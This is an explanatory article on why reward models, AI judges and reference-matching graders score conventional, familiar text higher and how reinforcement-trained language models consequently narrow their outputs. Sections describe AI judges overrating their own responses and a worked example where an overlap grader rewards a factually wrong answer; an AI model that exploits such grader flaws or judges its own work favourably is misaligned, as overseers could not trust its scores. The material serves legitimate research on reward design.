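# Reward models and graders that favour default or reference-like outputs, and how trained models converge

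## Reward models, graders and the outputs a trained model settles on

Developers train language models partly against automated scores. A program scores each response, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Models trained this way tend to give a narrower range of answers than the raw models they started from, and they often settle on a very conventional one. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the effect with a request for a joke about coffee. Five identical requests produced the same joke five times, in which the coffee files a police report because it got mugged. When asked for five jokes with a probability beside each, the model produced others, including one about a latte in therapy and one about a cold brew on a gap year.

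That example is an illustration for a figure, but an earlier count suggests the same pattern. *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny! (2023)* collected puns from ChatGPT and found that 25 of them made up about 90% of the total, and the top four made up more than half. An internet search turns up the same puns word for word.

A model's default is the response it gives most often when the prompt leaves the choice open. Its spread is how many different responses it gives to one prompt, and how evenly it gives them. Mode collapse is a loss of spread in which nearly all the probability falls on one or a few responses. The term comes from generative adversarial networks, an older kind of generative model that could grow more repetitive the longer it trained. Tied answers are different answers of equal quality, so quality gives no reason to prefer the default among them. Coffee jokes are a good test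 case because many of them are about equally good.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text, mostly from the web. The resulting base model continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions. Lambert (2025) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Given the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, Llama 3.1 405B Base completed it with George W. Bush, then went on to produce text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had also gone through the later training stages, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

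For any prompt, a model assigns each possible response a probability, which is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens. In reinforcement learning, "policy" means the model viewed as this probability distribution over responses. Narrowing is a change in the distribution's shape.

In supervised fine-tuning, the next stage, developers keep the next-token objective but train on example conversations. They usually count prediction errors only on the response, so the model learns to imitate particular answers token by token. The model's outputs may already lose some variety at this stage. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier researchers who blame the fine-tuning loss for overfitting and rigid chat templates for further restricting creativity.

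In reinforcement learning, the policy writes its own responses rather than learning from a supplied target text. A grader scores each response as a whole, and the update makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. "Grader" here means any automated scorer used in training, such as a reward model fit to preference data, an AI judge (a language model instructed to score or compare responses), a rubric, or a checker that tests whether an answer is correct. Because the score applies to the whole response, training pushes the policy toward any feature that consistently scores higher, whether or not developers intended to reward it.

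Training recipes differ a good deal in the graders they use. InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model, followed the three-step version that Lambert treats as canonical: fine-tuning on roughly 10,000 examples, training a reward model on comparisons for 33,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts. Tülu 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, used about a million fine-tuning examples and a million preference pairs, then a short run of reinforcement learning on about 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), DeepSeek-R1-Zero skipped supervised fine-tuning and learned only from rules that verified answers and format. The full DeepSeek-R1 alternated between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and added reward models for helpfulness and safety in its last stage. By 2026 some developers were training separate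 specialist models, nine for Kimi K3, and then distilling them into one.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes production training as a process in which teams keep revising the preference data, reward models and evaluation prompts. A released model has therefore been scored by several kinds of grader. Comparing it with its base model can show that its range of outputs narrowed, but not which grader caused the narrowing, or whether any did.

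### From comparisons to a score

A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra output layer that returns one number. Its training data consist of pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for the one that a person (or an AI judge) preferred. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, connects the numbers to the labels:

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / (exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

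Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the two responses, and r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x. The left-hand side is the probability that a labeller prefers y₁ to y₂, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 0.04 gives 51%, and a gap of 0.85 gives about 70%. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change it.

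Fitting a reward model means choosing the scores that make the labellers' recorded choices most probable. For each pair of responses, training minimises −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)), where y_c is the response the labeller chose and y_r is the one they rejected.

A labeller comparing two equally good jokes still has to pick one. If these choices split evenly across many labellers, the jokes get equal fitted scores. But if a small habit tips the choices, such as a preference for more familiar wording, the reward model records the habit as a difference in quality, because the formula has no separate term for it. AI judges make comparisons cheaper but don't remove this problem. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that their labels may inherit the judging model's biases.

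### The objective, and what "reference" means in it

With a reward in hand, developers train the policy to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x))

The policy in training is π, and π(·|x) is its distribution over responses to prompt x. E[r(x, y)] is the reward averaged over the training prompts and π's responses to them. The reference policy, π_ref, is the model before reinforcement learning. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as π favours responses that π_ref would rarely give. The coefficient β > 0 sets how heavily this divergence is penalised, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to π_ref and leaves it less room to increase reward.

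*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows why the first term needs the second. Suppose that 51% of labellers prefer one response and 49% the other, and that the reward model captures this split exactly. The majority's response then has a slightly higher reward, so a policy that maximises expected reward alone always gives that response and never the one that 49% of labellers preferred.

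The KL penalty counteracts this, although it rewards similarity to the reference policy rather than variety itself. A policy that always gives the same response incurs a penalty of β · log(1/p), where p is the probability of that response under the reference policy. The penalty is about 1.2β for a joke with p = 0.30 and about 4.6β for one with p = 0.01, so it is smallest when the policy collapses to the reference policy's default response. In the objective's closed-form solution, however, responses with exactly equal rewards keep the proportions they had under the reference policy, so in theory the penalty alone does not narrow the choice among them.

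Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a widely used method for this kind of training. It samples a group of answers to one prompt, scores each, and calculates each answer's advantage, which is the distance of its score from the group's average in standard deviations. Training then makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. For example, if a checker gives 1 for a correct answer to a maths problem and 0 for a wrong one, and two of eight attempts are correct, the average is 0.25. Each correct attempt then gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight receive the same score, every advantage is zero and the reward provides no signal on that prompt.

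Three things in this process are called a "reference". A reference answer is a stored answer that a grader compares with the policy's answer, as when a checker matches the last line of a solution against an answer key. A baseline response is one that an AI judge compares with the policy's response. The reward depends on which one the judge prefers, so resembling the baseline is not rewarded in itself. The reference policy is a model used in the KL penalty, and it plays no part in the grading.

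Authors also differ on which model the reference policy is. For Xiao and colleagues, it is the model after supervised fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues give the base model as their example, and they also use its probabilities to measure typicality, meaning how conventional a response is. Their notation uses the same model as the reference policy in training and as the measure of typicality, whereas a real pipeline may use two.

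### Kinds of narrowing, and their costs

The coffee joke shows outputs narrowing within one prompt. Zhang and colleagues also found this with a simpler request, to name a US state. Direct prompting produced California 95% of the time and Texas 4.8%.

Models can also narrow across prompts, giving much the same response to different requests. *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration (2024)* analysed 4,374 stories that OpenAI models generated from prompts asking for different virtual authors. The stories from gpt-3.5-turbo did not appear to change with the author, and particular names, tropes and literary devices kept recurring. The paper suggests too much alignment training as a possible cause but does not test this.

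Different models may also converge on similar outputs. In a post about their work, Zhang and colleagues remark informally that the same coffee joke comes back "no matter which model you try", but they give no count. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites research in which panels of models converged in their answers to open-ended questions.

These kinds of narrowing can occur separately. A model could tell a different coffee joke at each request and still draw on the same twenty jokes as all its competitors. Another could always give the same answer to a prompt, but one that no other model gives. How much narrowing a study finds also depends on how it measures spread, since two responses can differ in wording but agree in substance.

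Narrowing is often harmless. A model that always names Paris as the capital of France is working properly, and more varied answers would only add errors. Someone who wants a single coffee joke loses nothing if the default joke is decent. The harm appears when many people ask, or when one person asks repeatedly. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* lists more homogeneous ideas from groups among the consequences.

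On contested questions, the share of people who hold each view is useful information. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a population that prefers apples to oranges by 70% to 30% and a model that puts the preference at 90% to 10%. A restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish would want the true split, and a model that exaggerates the majority would mislead it. Xiao and colleagues also cite survey-based work in which models often put over 99% of their probability on the dominant opinion. The same problem arises when models simulate people, because repeating the typical response many times doesn't reproduce the variety in a population. In simulated conversations about giving to charity, Zhang and colleagues got a distribution of donations much closer to the human one when they prompted the model for several responses with probabilities.

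Training needs varied outputs, even for problems with a single right answer. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) points out that repeated attempts at a proof help only if they try different lines of reasoning. *PRISM* (2026) describes how improvement stalls once the sampled answers collapse and the reward comes from variants of one solution. GRPO is especially vulnerable to this because near-identical answers tend to get identical scores. *RePO* (2025) names this loss of variety, along with prompts that are too easy or too hard, as reasons the training signal fades.

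### Cause or accompaniment

Even if graders give default outputs higher scores and trained models settle on those outputs, the scores may not have caused the models' outputs to narrow.

Zhang and colleagues argue that one cause of mode collapse lies in the preference data. They say human labellers prefer familiar text, so the more typical of two equally good responses gets a higher score. This typicality bias would favour the default even with a perfect reward model and perfect optimisation. The ICML version of *Verbalized Sampling* still gives the bias a central role in mode collapse.

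Xiao and colleagues attribute the problem to the algorithm. In their analysis, the KL penalty passes the reference policy's biases on to the trained model even when the reward represents human preferences perfectly. The two accounts are compatible, partly because they have different targets. Xiao and colleagues want the policy's probabilities to match the proportions of human preference, while Zhang and colleagues are concerned with the spread among equally good answers.

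Other evidence narrows down the training stage at which diversity falls but doesn't identify the mechanism. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* reports a study by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and direct preference optimisation, which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model, reduced it. Either the preferences in the pairs or the way the method uses them could have caused the drop. *RePO* calls falling diversity a common drawback of GRPO, even though developers often run GRPO with checkers that return 1 or 0 for correctness and don't reward familiar phrasing.

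Testing whether a grader narrows a model's outputs requires changing the grader while holding the data, the starting model and the algorithm fixed. A correlation between the grader's scores and the model's defaults is not enough, because optimisation might have narrowed the outputs anyway. If the outputs regain variety when the grader stops giving typical text higher scores, those scores were a cause of the narrowing, and the size of the recovery measures how much of it they explain.

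## Why reward models and AI judges score familiar text higher

A grader can acquire a preference for familiar text in two ways. Labellers may favour such text, and the grader then learns this preference from their labels. Developers also usually build graders from pretrained language models, which already assign high probability to conventional text, so a grader may favour it before being trained on any labels.

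### Familiarity and the human rater

Zhang and colleagues base their hypothesis about raters on older research in cognitive psychology. It rests partly on the mere-exposure effect, which Robert Zajonc described in 1968. People tend to like something more the more often they encounter it. The hypothesis also draws on processing fluency, which is how easily a reader takes in a text. People tend to judge text as truer and better when it is easy to process. Zhang and colleagues also cite the availability heuristic (content that comes easily to mind seems more likely) and schema congruity theory, which predicts that people examine information less critically when it fits their expectations.

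Mere exposure and fluency lead to slightly different predictions. Mere exposure depends on what a particular rater has seen before, whereas fluency depends more on how the text is written, so a clear sentence can be fluent even if nobody has read it before. Familiarity might also lower the scores of some responses. A coffee joke that the rater has heard ten times is easy to process but no longer surprising.

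To make the hypothesis testable, Zhang and colleagues split the reward into a part that reflects quality and a part that reflects typicality:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π_ref(y|x) + ε(x)

Here r_true is the true usefulness of response y to prompt x, π_ref(y|x) is the probability of the response under a base model, and ε is noise. The weight α measures typicality bias and is zero if there is none.

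The base model's probability stands in for familiarity, but the calculation contains nothing about what any individual rater has read.

### The HelpSteer test

HelpSteer is an NVIDIA dataset in which people rated individual responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues used the correctness rating as the measure of true usefulness and the helpfulness rating as the reward. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses that answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. They measured each response's typicality as its average log-probability per token under two base models, Llama 3.1 405B Base and GLM 4.5 Base. They then fitted a Bradley-Terry regression to see how well the difference in typicality predicted which response had the higher helpfulness rating.

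The estimated weight was 0.57 under Llama and 0.65 under GLM, with standard errors of about 0.07. Both estimates are far from zero (p < 10⁻¹⁴). Zhang and colleagues also ran the regression on all 28,283 pairs, including those with different correctness ratings, and added the difference in correctness as a second predictor.

| Base model | Pairs | Number of pairs | Typicality weight | Change in win probability, from 1 SD less typical to 1 SD more typical |
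|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Equal correctness | 6,874 | 0.57 | +17 points |
| GLM 4.5 | Equal correctness | 6,874 | 0.65 | +19 points |
| Llama 3.1 405B | All, adjusted for correctness | 28,283 | 0.46 | +28 points |
| GLM 4.5 | All, adjusted for correctness | 28,283 | 0.49 | +29 points |

The last column compares a response that is one standard deviation (SD) less typical than its rival with a response that is one SD more typical. For pairs with equal correctness, the chance of being preferred rises from roughly 41% to 59%, so a one-SD advantage in typicality adds about 9 percentage points to an even chance. The published odds ratios imply that one SD in these pairs is about 0.6 in average log-probability, which makes tokens in the more typical response about 1.8 times as probable, on average, as tokens in the other.

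The weights are lower in the larger set, but the changes in win probability are greater. The responses in that set vary more in typicality, so one SD is about twice as large.

The fitted weights also can't be used directly as α in the reward formula, because the formula multiplies α by the log-probability of the whole response, whereas the regression used the average per token. For two responses of 200 tokens each, a weight of 0.57 on the average equals a weight of about 0.003 on the total. This difference affects any estimate of how far the bias would narrow a trained policy.

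### What else the typicality weight could contain

Two answers can be equally correct while one is better organised, more complete or closer to what the user asked. If better answers also tend to be more probable under a base model, the regression will attribute some of their advantage to typicality.

Familiar text probably scores higher partly because it tends to be clearer and more relevant. The base model calculates the probability of a response given the prompt, so an off-topic answer should get a low probability even if its wording is conventional. Garbled sentences and abrupt changes of topic are also improbable, and raters are right to mark them down. Processing fluency is similarly ambiguous. A rater who scores an easily read explanation higher may be biased, or may be correctly reporting that the explanation is easier to use.

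Completeness could raise or lower the estimate. A specific example or an unusual but useful caveat can make an answer both more helpful and less predictable, so the regression would understate the bias. Length could also affect the estimate, and neither of the reported regressions includes a term for it. Later tokens are often easier to predict because more text precedes them, so a longer response may have a higher average log-probability, and raters often choose longer responses.

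Two responses with the same rating may also differ in accuracy, because a rating scale has only a few steps.

At a given level of rated correctness, raters found more typical responses more helpful, and this result holds for more than one base model. But the weight is best read as typicality bias plus the effect of any other qualities that go with typicality. An experiment could separate the bias from these qualities by having people compare a response with a rewording that keeps the content, length and clarity but uses less conventional phrasing.

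Zhang and colleagues offer a second, broader check with weaker controls. They took 2,500 pairs from each of four preference datasets and measured how often a base model gave the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. Across five base models, the rate ranged from 51.6% to 61.7%. The paper's text describes the results as 4 to 12 points above chance, but several for OpenAI's TL;DR summarisation data are less than 4 points above it. The labels in one of the datasets, UltraFeedback, came from GPT-4 rather than people.

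These pairs are not matched on quality, so agreement above 50% isn't by itself evidence of bias. If a base model gives better answers a higher probability, it will agree with unbiased raters more than half the time. The figures are more useful for limiting how large the effect could be. In every dataset, the preferred response was the less probable one under the base model in at least 38% of pairs, so the labels contain a good deal of information that typicality does not capture.

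### Word frequency in reward models

A reward model trained on such labels could learn the same habit. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, looked for it in ten public reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, most of them near the top of the leaderboard for RewardBench, a reward model benchmark. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as a response to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The models built on Llama 3 had about 128,000 tokens to score, and those built on Gemma had about 256,000. They repeated this with "best" and "worst" in place of "greatest".

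They then compared the scores with each word's frequency in written and spoken English. More common words scored higher in all ten models for "best", eight for "greatest" and seven for "worst" (counting only slopes with p < 0.05). Christian, Kirk and colleagues liken this to the mere-exposure effect and find it surprising, because a reward model is supposed to add information about quality that word probabilities lack.

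Positive words are more common in English than negative ones, however, and a positive word is a sensible answer to a question about the best thing ever. When the researchers controlled for each word's emotional tone, the number of models with a positive frequency effect fell from ten to two for "best" and from eight to five for "greatest", but rose from seven to eight for "worst". Common words tend to be positive, which makes them poor answers to the "worst" question, so controlling for tone reveals a frequency effect that tone had partly hidden.

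The evidence for a frequency effect separate from tone is therefore fairly good for the negative question and weak for "best". The counts also don't measure the size of the effect, and a small slope can be statistically significant when a regression covers a large vocabulary.

A trend across the whole vocabulary may not hold for the highest-scoring responses either, which training reinforces most. In the smallest of the ten models, built on Gemma 2 2B, the top-scoring responses for "greatest" included variants of "love", but also "felicity" and "sonder". "Sonder", which the writer John Koenig coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own, scored above "wonder". So frequency can raise scores on average while a rare word still outscores nearly every common one.

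One-word answers also differ greatly from the responses that reward models usually score. A word's frequency doesn't determine how familiar a sentence is, since a very unusual sentence can contain an ordinary word and a cliché can contain a rare one. Christian, Kirk and colleagues suggest that the reward model inherits the effect from the language model it is built on. Their frequency results cannot test that explanation, because the labels could have produced the same slope.

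### What the base model contributes

A follow-up study, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), separated the two routes by changing the base model while keeping the labels fixed. It examined words associated with two broad kinds of value. Agency covers individual goals, with words such as "freedom" and "success", and communion covers relationships, with words such as "love" and "family".

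The first analysis used the same ten public reward models and 54 versions of the question. For positively worded questions, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words for Gemma-based models, compared with 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for Llama-based models. The underlying language models showed the same split in the probabilities they assigned to these words, both before and after instruction tuning.

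Christian, Thompson and colleagues also compared the language models directly. The theory of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty allows any two models to be treated as a "before" and "after". Up to a constant for each prompt, the log of the ratio between their probabilities is then proportional to the reward that would have turned the first model into the second. Raw ratios give extreme values to tokens that neither model would ever produce, so the researchers weighted each one by the token's average probability under the two models:

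½ (p + q) · (log q − log p)

Here p and q are the token's probabilities under the first and second models. In all 21 comparisons between instruction-tuned Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, the implied reward for moving from Gemma to Llama was higher for "Freedom" than for "Love". The gap generally increased with model size.

Public reward models differ in their training data as well as their base models, so the researchers trained their own. They started from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, trained both on the same comparisons with the same settings, and scored the whole vocabulary after every 1,000 training steps. With about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork preference dataset, the gap between the two models was widest at the start and narrowed over the first four checkpoints. The Gemma-based model's scores rose for agency words such as "choice", and the Llama-based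 model's rose for communion words such as "families". The gap stabilised about a third of the way through training and never closed.

Training on more data reduced the difference between reward models built on Llama and Gemma. In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from a second dataset, mitigating the difference took about 100,000. That number may not hold for other models, since reward models built on Qwen still differed from both of the others after 100,000 comparisons in an exploratory test. A pair of public reward models from another group showed a striking gap after more than 630,000 comparisons. However, their training method deliberately preserved the language model's ability to generate text and may have preserved the model's leanings too.

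These runs are the best causal evidence that a reward model's scores depend on the language model it started from. The runs differed only in their starting model, so the labels cannot explain the difference in scores. The link with typicality is also fairly close, because each family of reward models gave higher scores to the kind of word that was more probable under its own base models.

But the experiment tested value words, and it compared one base model with another. A tendency that Llama and Gemma share, such as a preference for conventional phrasing, would cancel out in that comparison. The results make it plausible that reward models carry over a preference for typical text from their base models, but don't measure its strength.

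### A few hundred labels can teach a format

Labels also have a strong influence when they consistently point in one direction. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) showed this for formatting in *From Lists to Emojis*, using models that are now old. They took response pairs from UltraFeedback and removed every sample that contained the format under study. A reward model trained on the rest scored a response with a list higher than the same response without one in 51% of test pairs, which is close to no preference. They then added a small number of pairs in which the preferred response had a list and the rejected one did not.

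Adding 0.14% of such pairs raised the figure to 71.5%, and adding 0.7% raised it to 77.5%, but doubling that to 1.4% raised it only to 79.5%. For bold text, the figure rose less evenly, from a baseline of 57.5% to 66% with 0.35% of added data and 88% with 0.7%. The full dataset had 71,600 pairs before the samples with these formats were removed, so 0.7% is about 500 pairs at most.

The experiment's design made the preference for the format unusually easy to learn. Every added pair favoured the format, and the researchers had removed the other examples, so nothing else in the data contradicted it. A human habit that tips 55% of close decisions would be a much noisier signal. Still, the experiment shows how little data a reward model needs to pick up a surface feature when no other evidence bears on it.

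Zhang, Xiong and colleagues also tested existing graders on six formats: bold text, lists, emojis, exclamation marks, links and an affirmative tone. For each format, they used 200 pairs of responses that differed only in that format, which is a much cleaner comparison than matching different responses on a correctness rating. GPT-4 Turbo, acting as a judge, chose the formatted version in 75.75% to 89.5% of pairs, depending on the format. The reward models' preferences varied more between formats. FsfairX-Llama-3-8B gave the higher score to bold text in 95.5% of pairs but to emojis in only 15%. ArmoRM, which scores several attributes separately, strongly preferred bold text (98%) but had almost no preference for lists (50.5%).

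This variety is hard to explain by a single preference for familiar text. Bold headings and bulleted lists are common in chatbot replies but much less so in novels or conversation, so whether a list is typical depends on the text it is compared with. A base model's probabilities may not reflect what has become standard in assistant replies, but a reward model can learn that standard from labelled examples. Some graders also penalise conventional features. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems. An older model favoured verbose correct answers, while several newer ones penalised them, apparently because their developers had overcorrected for the earlier preference for length.

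In the preference datasets that Zhang, Xiong and colleagues examined, both people and GPT-4 favoured longer responses and those with more bold text, lists, exclamation marks and affirmative openings. GPT-4's preferences were typically stronger, and it also favoured emojis and links, which people did not. Replacing human labellers with an AI judge can therefore add preferences that the human labels lacked.

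The judge's instructions may affect how strongly it prefers certain formats. Format preferences were weaker in UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 scored instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness separately and the average determined the label. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues suggest that attention to specific qualities reduced the influence of format. The datasets also differ in their prompts and responses, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the instructions.

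### Sensitivity to a particular model's style

Text can also be familiar because it resembles a particular language model's writing. Much preference data consists of model-written responses, and a reward model might learn to recognise the style of the models whose responses were often preferred.

Fein and colleagues measured this with ten language models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, using 4,800 responses that 24 models wrote to real user prompts. They calculated how probable each response was under one of the ten models, per byte of text so that models with different tokenisers could be compared. They then subtracted the median of the same measure across the other nine. A high result means the response is more characteristic of that model than of the rest. Finally, they correlated these results with scores from five reward models.

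The correlations were weak, averaging 0.08 to 0.12 in absolute value across the ten language models, depending on the reward model. Squaring them gives a rough estimate of how much of the variation in the ranking of rewards is associated with style, about 1%. Some pairings of a reward model with a language model had much stronger correlations, of 0.2 to 0.4 in either direction, or about 4% to 16% of the variation. The leading reward models were about as sensitive to style as the old one.

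A small average correlation could still matter in training if one style consistently receives a slightly higher reward, because a policy can drift a long way towards that style. But the average includes penalties as well as rewards. A reward model that gives lower scores to responses characteristic of Llama 2 contributes as much to it as one that gives them higher scores, so 0.1 doesn't measure how much reward models favour familiar text.

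The subtraction step limits the result further. If all ten language models assign high probability to a conventional phrase, the measure removes that shared component and leaves only what sets one model apart. Fein and colleagues designed the measure this way to isolate the style of individual models. A reward model could therefore strongly favour text to which every language model assigns high probability and still show no style sensitivity.

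The correlation could also have ordinary causes. Text that is unusually probable under a newer, stronger model may simply be better. A Bradley-Terry reward model learns only from differences between responses to the same prompt, but the calculation pools responses to different prompts, so some of the correlation may come from the kinds of prompt that attract high scores. Fein and colleagues also found significant correlations under several other versions of the calculation, including different panels of models. They expect a simple linear repair to leave some biases in place, including style sensitivity.

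Reward models may also prefer responses from related models. Fein and colleagues cite work by Malik and colleagues in which reward models ranked responses from their own base model's lineage slightly higher on average. Malik and colleagues also observed that reinforcement learning worked better when the reward model and the policy had the same base model. A shared style might explain part of that benefit, in which case some of the apparent improvement would come from the reward model scoring familiar text higher.

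### AI judges and their own writing

The best-known version of this problem in AI judges is self-preference, a tendency to overrate responses that the judge wrote itself. A judge may often choose its own responses because they are better, so measuring self-preference requires an independent standard of quality.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, a study first released in 2024, used human choices as that standard. Their data came from Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' responses to the same request. Eight models from that dataset acted as judges. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, so that a preference for the first or second position would average out. The measure of bias was

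P(judge chooses its own response | people preferred it) − P(judge chooses the other response | people preferred the other)

A judge scores zero if it agrees with people equally often whether they prefer its own response or the other one. GPT-4 had the highest score, 0.520. It agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its response, but only 42.5% when they preferred the other one. In one example, a user asked for a list of blue items and no further explanation. GPT-4 first explained that it couldn't see physical objects, while GPT-3.5-Turbo went straight to the list. People preferred the direct answer, but GPT-4 as a judge preferred its own.

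The counts behind the 0.520 suggest a weaker self-preference. People preferred GPT-4's response in 1,960 of 2,238 comparisons (88%), and GPT-4 chose its own response in 2,012 (90%), a difference of only about two percentage points. The score is large because people preferred the other response in only 278 comparisons, and GPT-4 chose its own in 160 of those, which is more than half.

Noise in the human labels would have a similar effect. When one model's responses are usually better, some of its recorded losses will be votes where a hurried or idiosyncratic voter picked the worse response. A competent judge would disagree with those votes and appear to favour itself. The measure is therefore likely to give strong models higher scores than weak ones. The results partly fit that pattern. GPT-4 scored highest, while three old open models, oasst-pythia-12b, dolly-v2-12b and stablelm-tuned-alpha-7b,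 scored below zero, which means they agreed with people more often when their own response had lost.

### Does perplexity explain self-preference?

The judges were not told which model had written which response, so any self-preference must come from something in the text. An earlier study by Panickssery and colleagues had linked self-preference to a model's ability to recognise its own writing. Wataoka and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation based on perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is, on average, under a given model. Models tend to produce text that has low perplexity for them, so a judge that favours low-perplexity text will favour its own responses without recognising them as its own.

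To test this, they grouped pairs of responses by the difference in perplexity and compared the judge's choices with human choices in each group. Of the six models whose perplexities they could calculate, four (Vicuna-7b, Vicuna-13b, Koala-13b and oasst-pythia-12b) favoured low-perplexity responses more strongly than people did. The comparison with people matters because low-perplexity responses may be better. If quality alone explained the judges' choices, and human votes captured it fully, the judges should have favoured these responses about as much as people did.

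They then compared pairs that included the judge's own response with pairs that didn't. At a given difference in perplexity, the four judges chose the lower-perplexity response at similar rates in both groups, so authorship seemed to add little beyond perplexity. If that is right, self-preference is a special case of a wider preference for familiar text, and a judge will also overrate other models that write the way it does.

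The most serious gap in this explanation concerns GPT-4, which had the highest self-preference score. Wataoka and colleagues had to leave it and GPT-3.5-Turbo out of the perplexity test because they couldn't obtain the necessary probabilities. They added Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, all of which responded to perplexity more strongly than people did. But the dataset had no human votes on those models' responses, so the added tests could not show whether perplexity explained any preference the models had for their own writing.

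A preference for low-perplexity text also does not predict which models show self-preference. Oasst-pythia-12b favoured low-perplexity responses more than people did, yet its self-preference score was negative. This might be because the score depends on how strong the judge's own responses are, but that would also make it a poor test of the perplexity explanation for the other models. Dolly-v2-12b and stablelm-tuned-alpha-7b were also exceptions to the general pattern. They chose differently when a pair included their own response than when it did not, so perplexity did not explain the whole effect of authorship.

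Even where the pattern holds, it is a correlation. Wataoka and colleagues raise the possibility that a judge gives a high-perplexity response a low score because it understands the subject poorly. The score would then reflect limited competence more than a preference for familiar wording. Pairs that Chatbot Arena voters marked as tied would allow a more direct test, since a judge without self-preference should choose its own response in about half of them. Rewording one response in a tied pair while keeping its content would show whether perplexity itself affects the choice.

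## Graders that score an answer against a reference

A grader can also favour one kind of text because developers give it a stored answer to compare with the policy's. Exact matching works when the answer is a number or a multiple-choice letter. Longer answers need a looser measure of similarity, because two good ones rarely use the same words. Every such measure rewards something besides quality, and several give the stored answer the highest score even when other answers are equally good.

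### Overlap and embedding similarity

The simplest measure counts the words that the response and the reference have in common, ignoring the prompt. Precision is the fraction of the response's tokens that also occur in the reference, recall is the fraction of the reference's tokens that also occur in the response, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. When the two texts have the same length, all three are equal.

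Suppose the reference is "The drug lowers blood pressure by relaxing the blood vessels", which has ten tokens if each word counts as one.

| Response | Correct? | Shared tokens | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug raises blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels | No | 8 of 10 | 0.8 |
| It widens arteries, so pressure in the blood vessels falls | Yes | 4 of 10 | 0.4 |

The wrong answer changes only two words of the reference, but those words make it false. If a GRPO group contained four copies of each response, the average score would be 0.6 and the standard deviation 0.2. The wrong answer would get an advantage of +1 and the correct one −1, so training would make the policy more likely to give the wrong answer. Among correct answers, F1 favours the one closest to the reference's wording. Storing several references per prompt helps only with the wordings those references include.

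Embedding similarity compares vectors instead of word counts. An encoder model turns each text into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. A paraphrase can score well under this method, but texts on the same topic and in the same register also tend to have similar vectors. "Raises" and "lowers" occur in much the same contexts, so an answer that wrongly swaps one for the other may still score highly.

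*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of greater overlap accompanying lower quality. The researchers trained two copies of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to imitate GPT-5-Chat, one by fine-tuning on its responses and the other by reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned copy shared more short word sequences with GPT-5-Chat, but GPT-4o scored its answers lower than the other copy's.

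Some developers still train on F1. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, reports that a search agent collapsed when F1 was its only reward, but not when its reward had several components. The result comes from one practitioner's small training runs, and a collapse in training does not necessarily mean that the agent's answers became less varied.

### The probability of the reference answer

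Another design uses the policy's own probabilities as the measure. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, have the policy write its reasoning z and a final answer. A program then removes that answer, puts the reference answer y* in its place and runs the whole sequence through the policy again. The score is the average probability of the reference's tokens:

r = (1/|y*|) · Σᵢ π(y*ᵢ | x, z, y*₍<ᵢ₎)

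The program also calculates r′, the same average when the reference follows the prompt with no reasoning in between. The reward is r − r′, limited to the range 0 to 1, so it measures how much the reasoning raised the probability of the reference.

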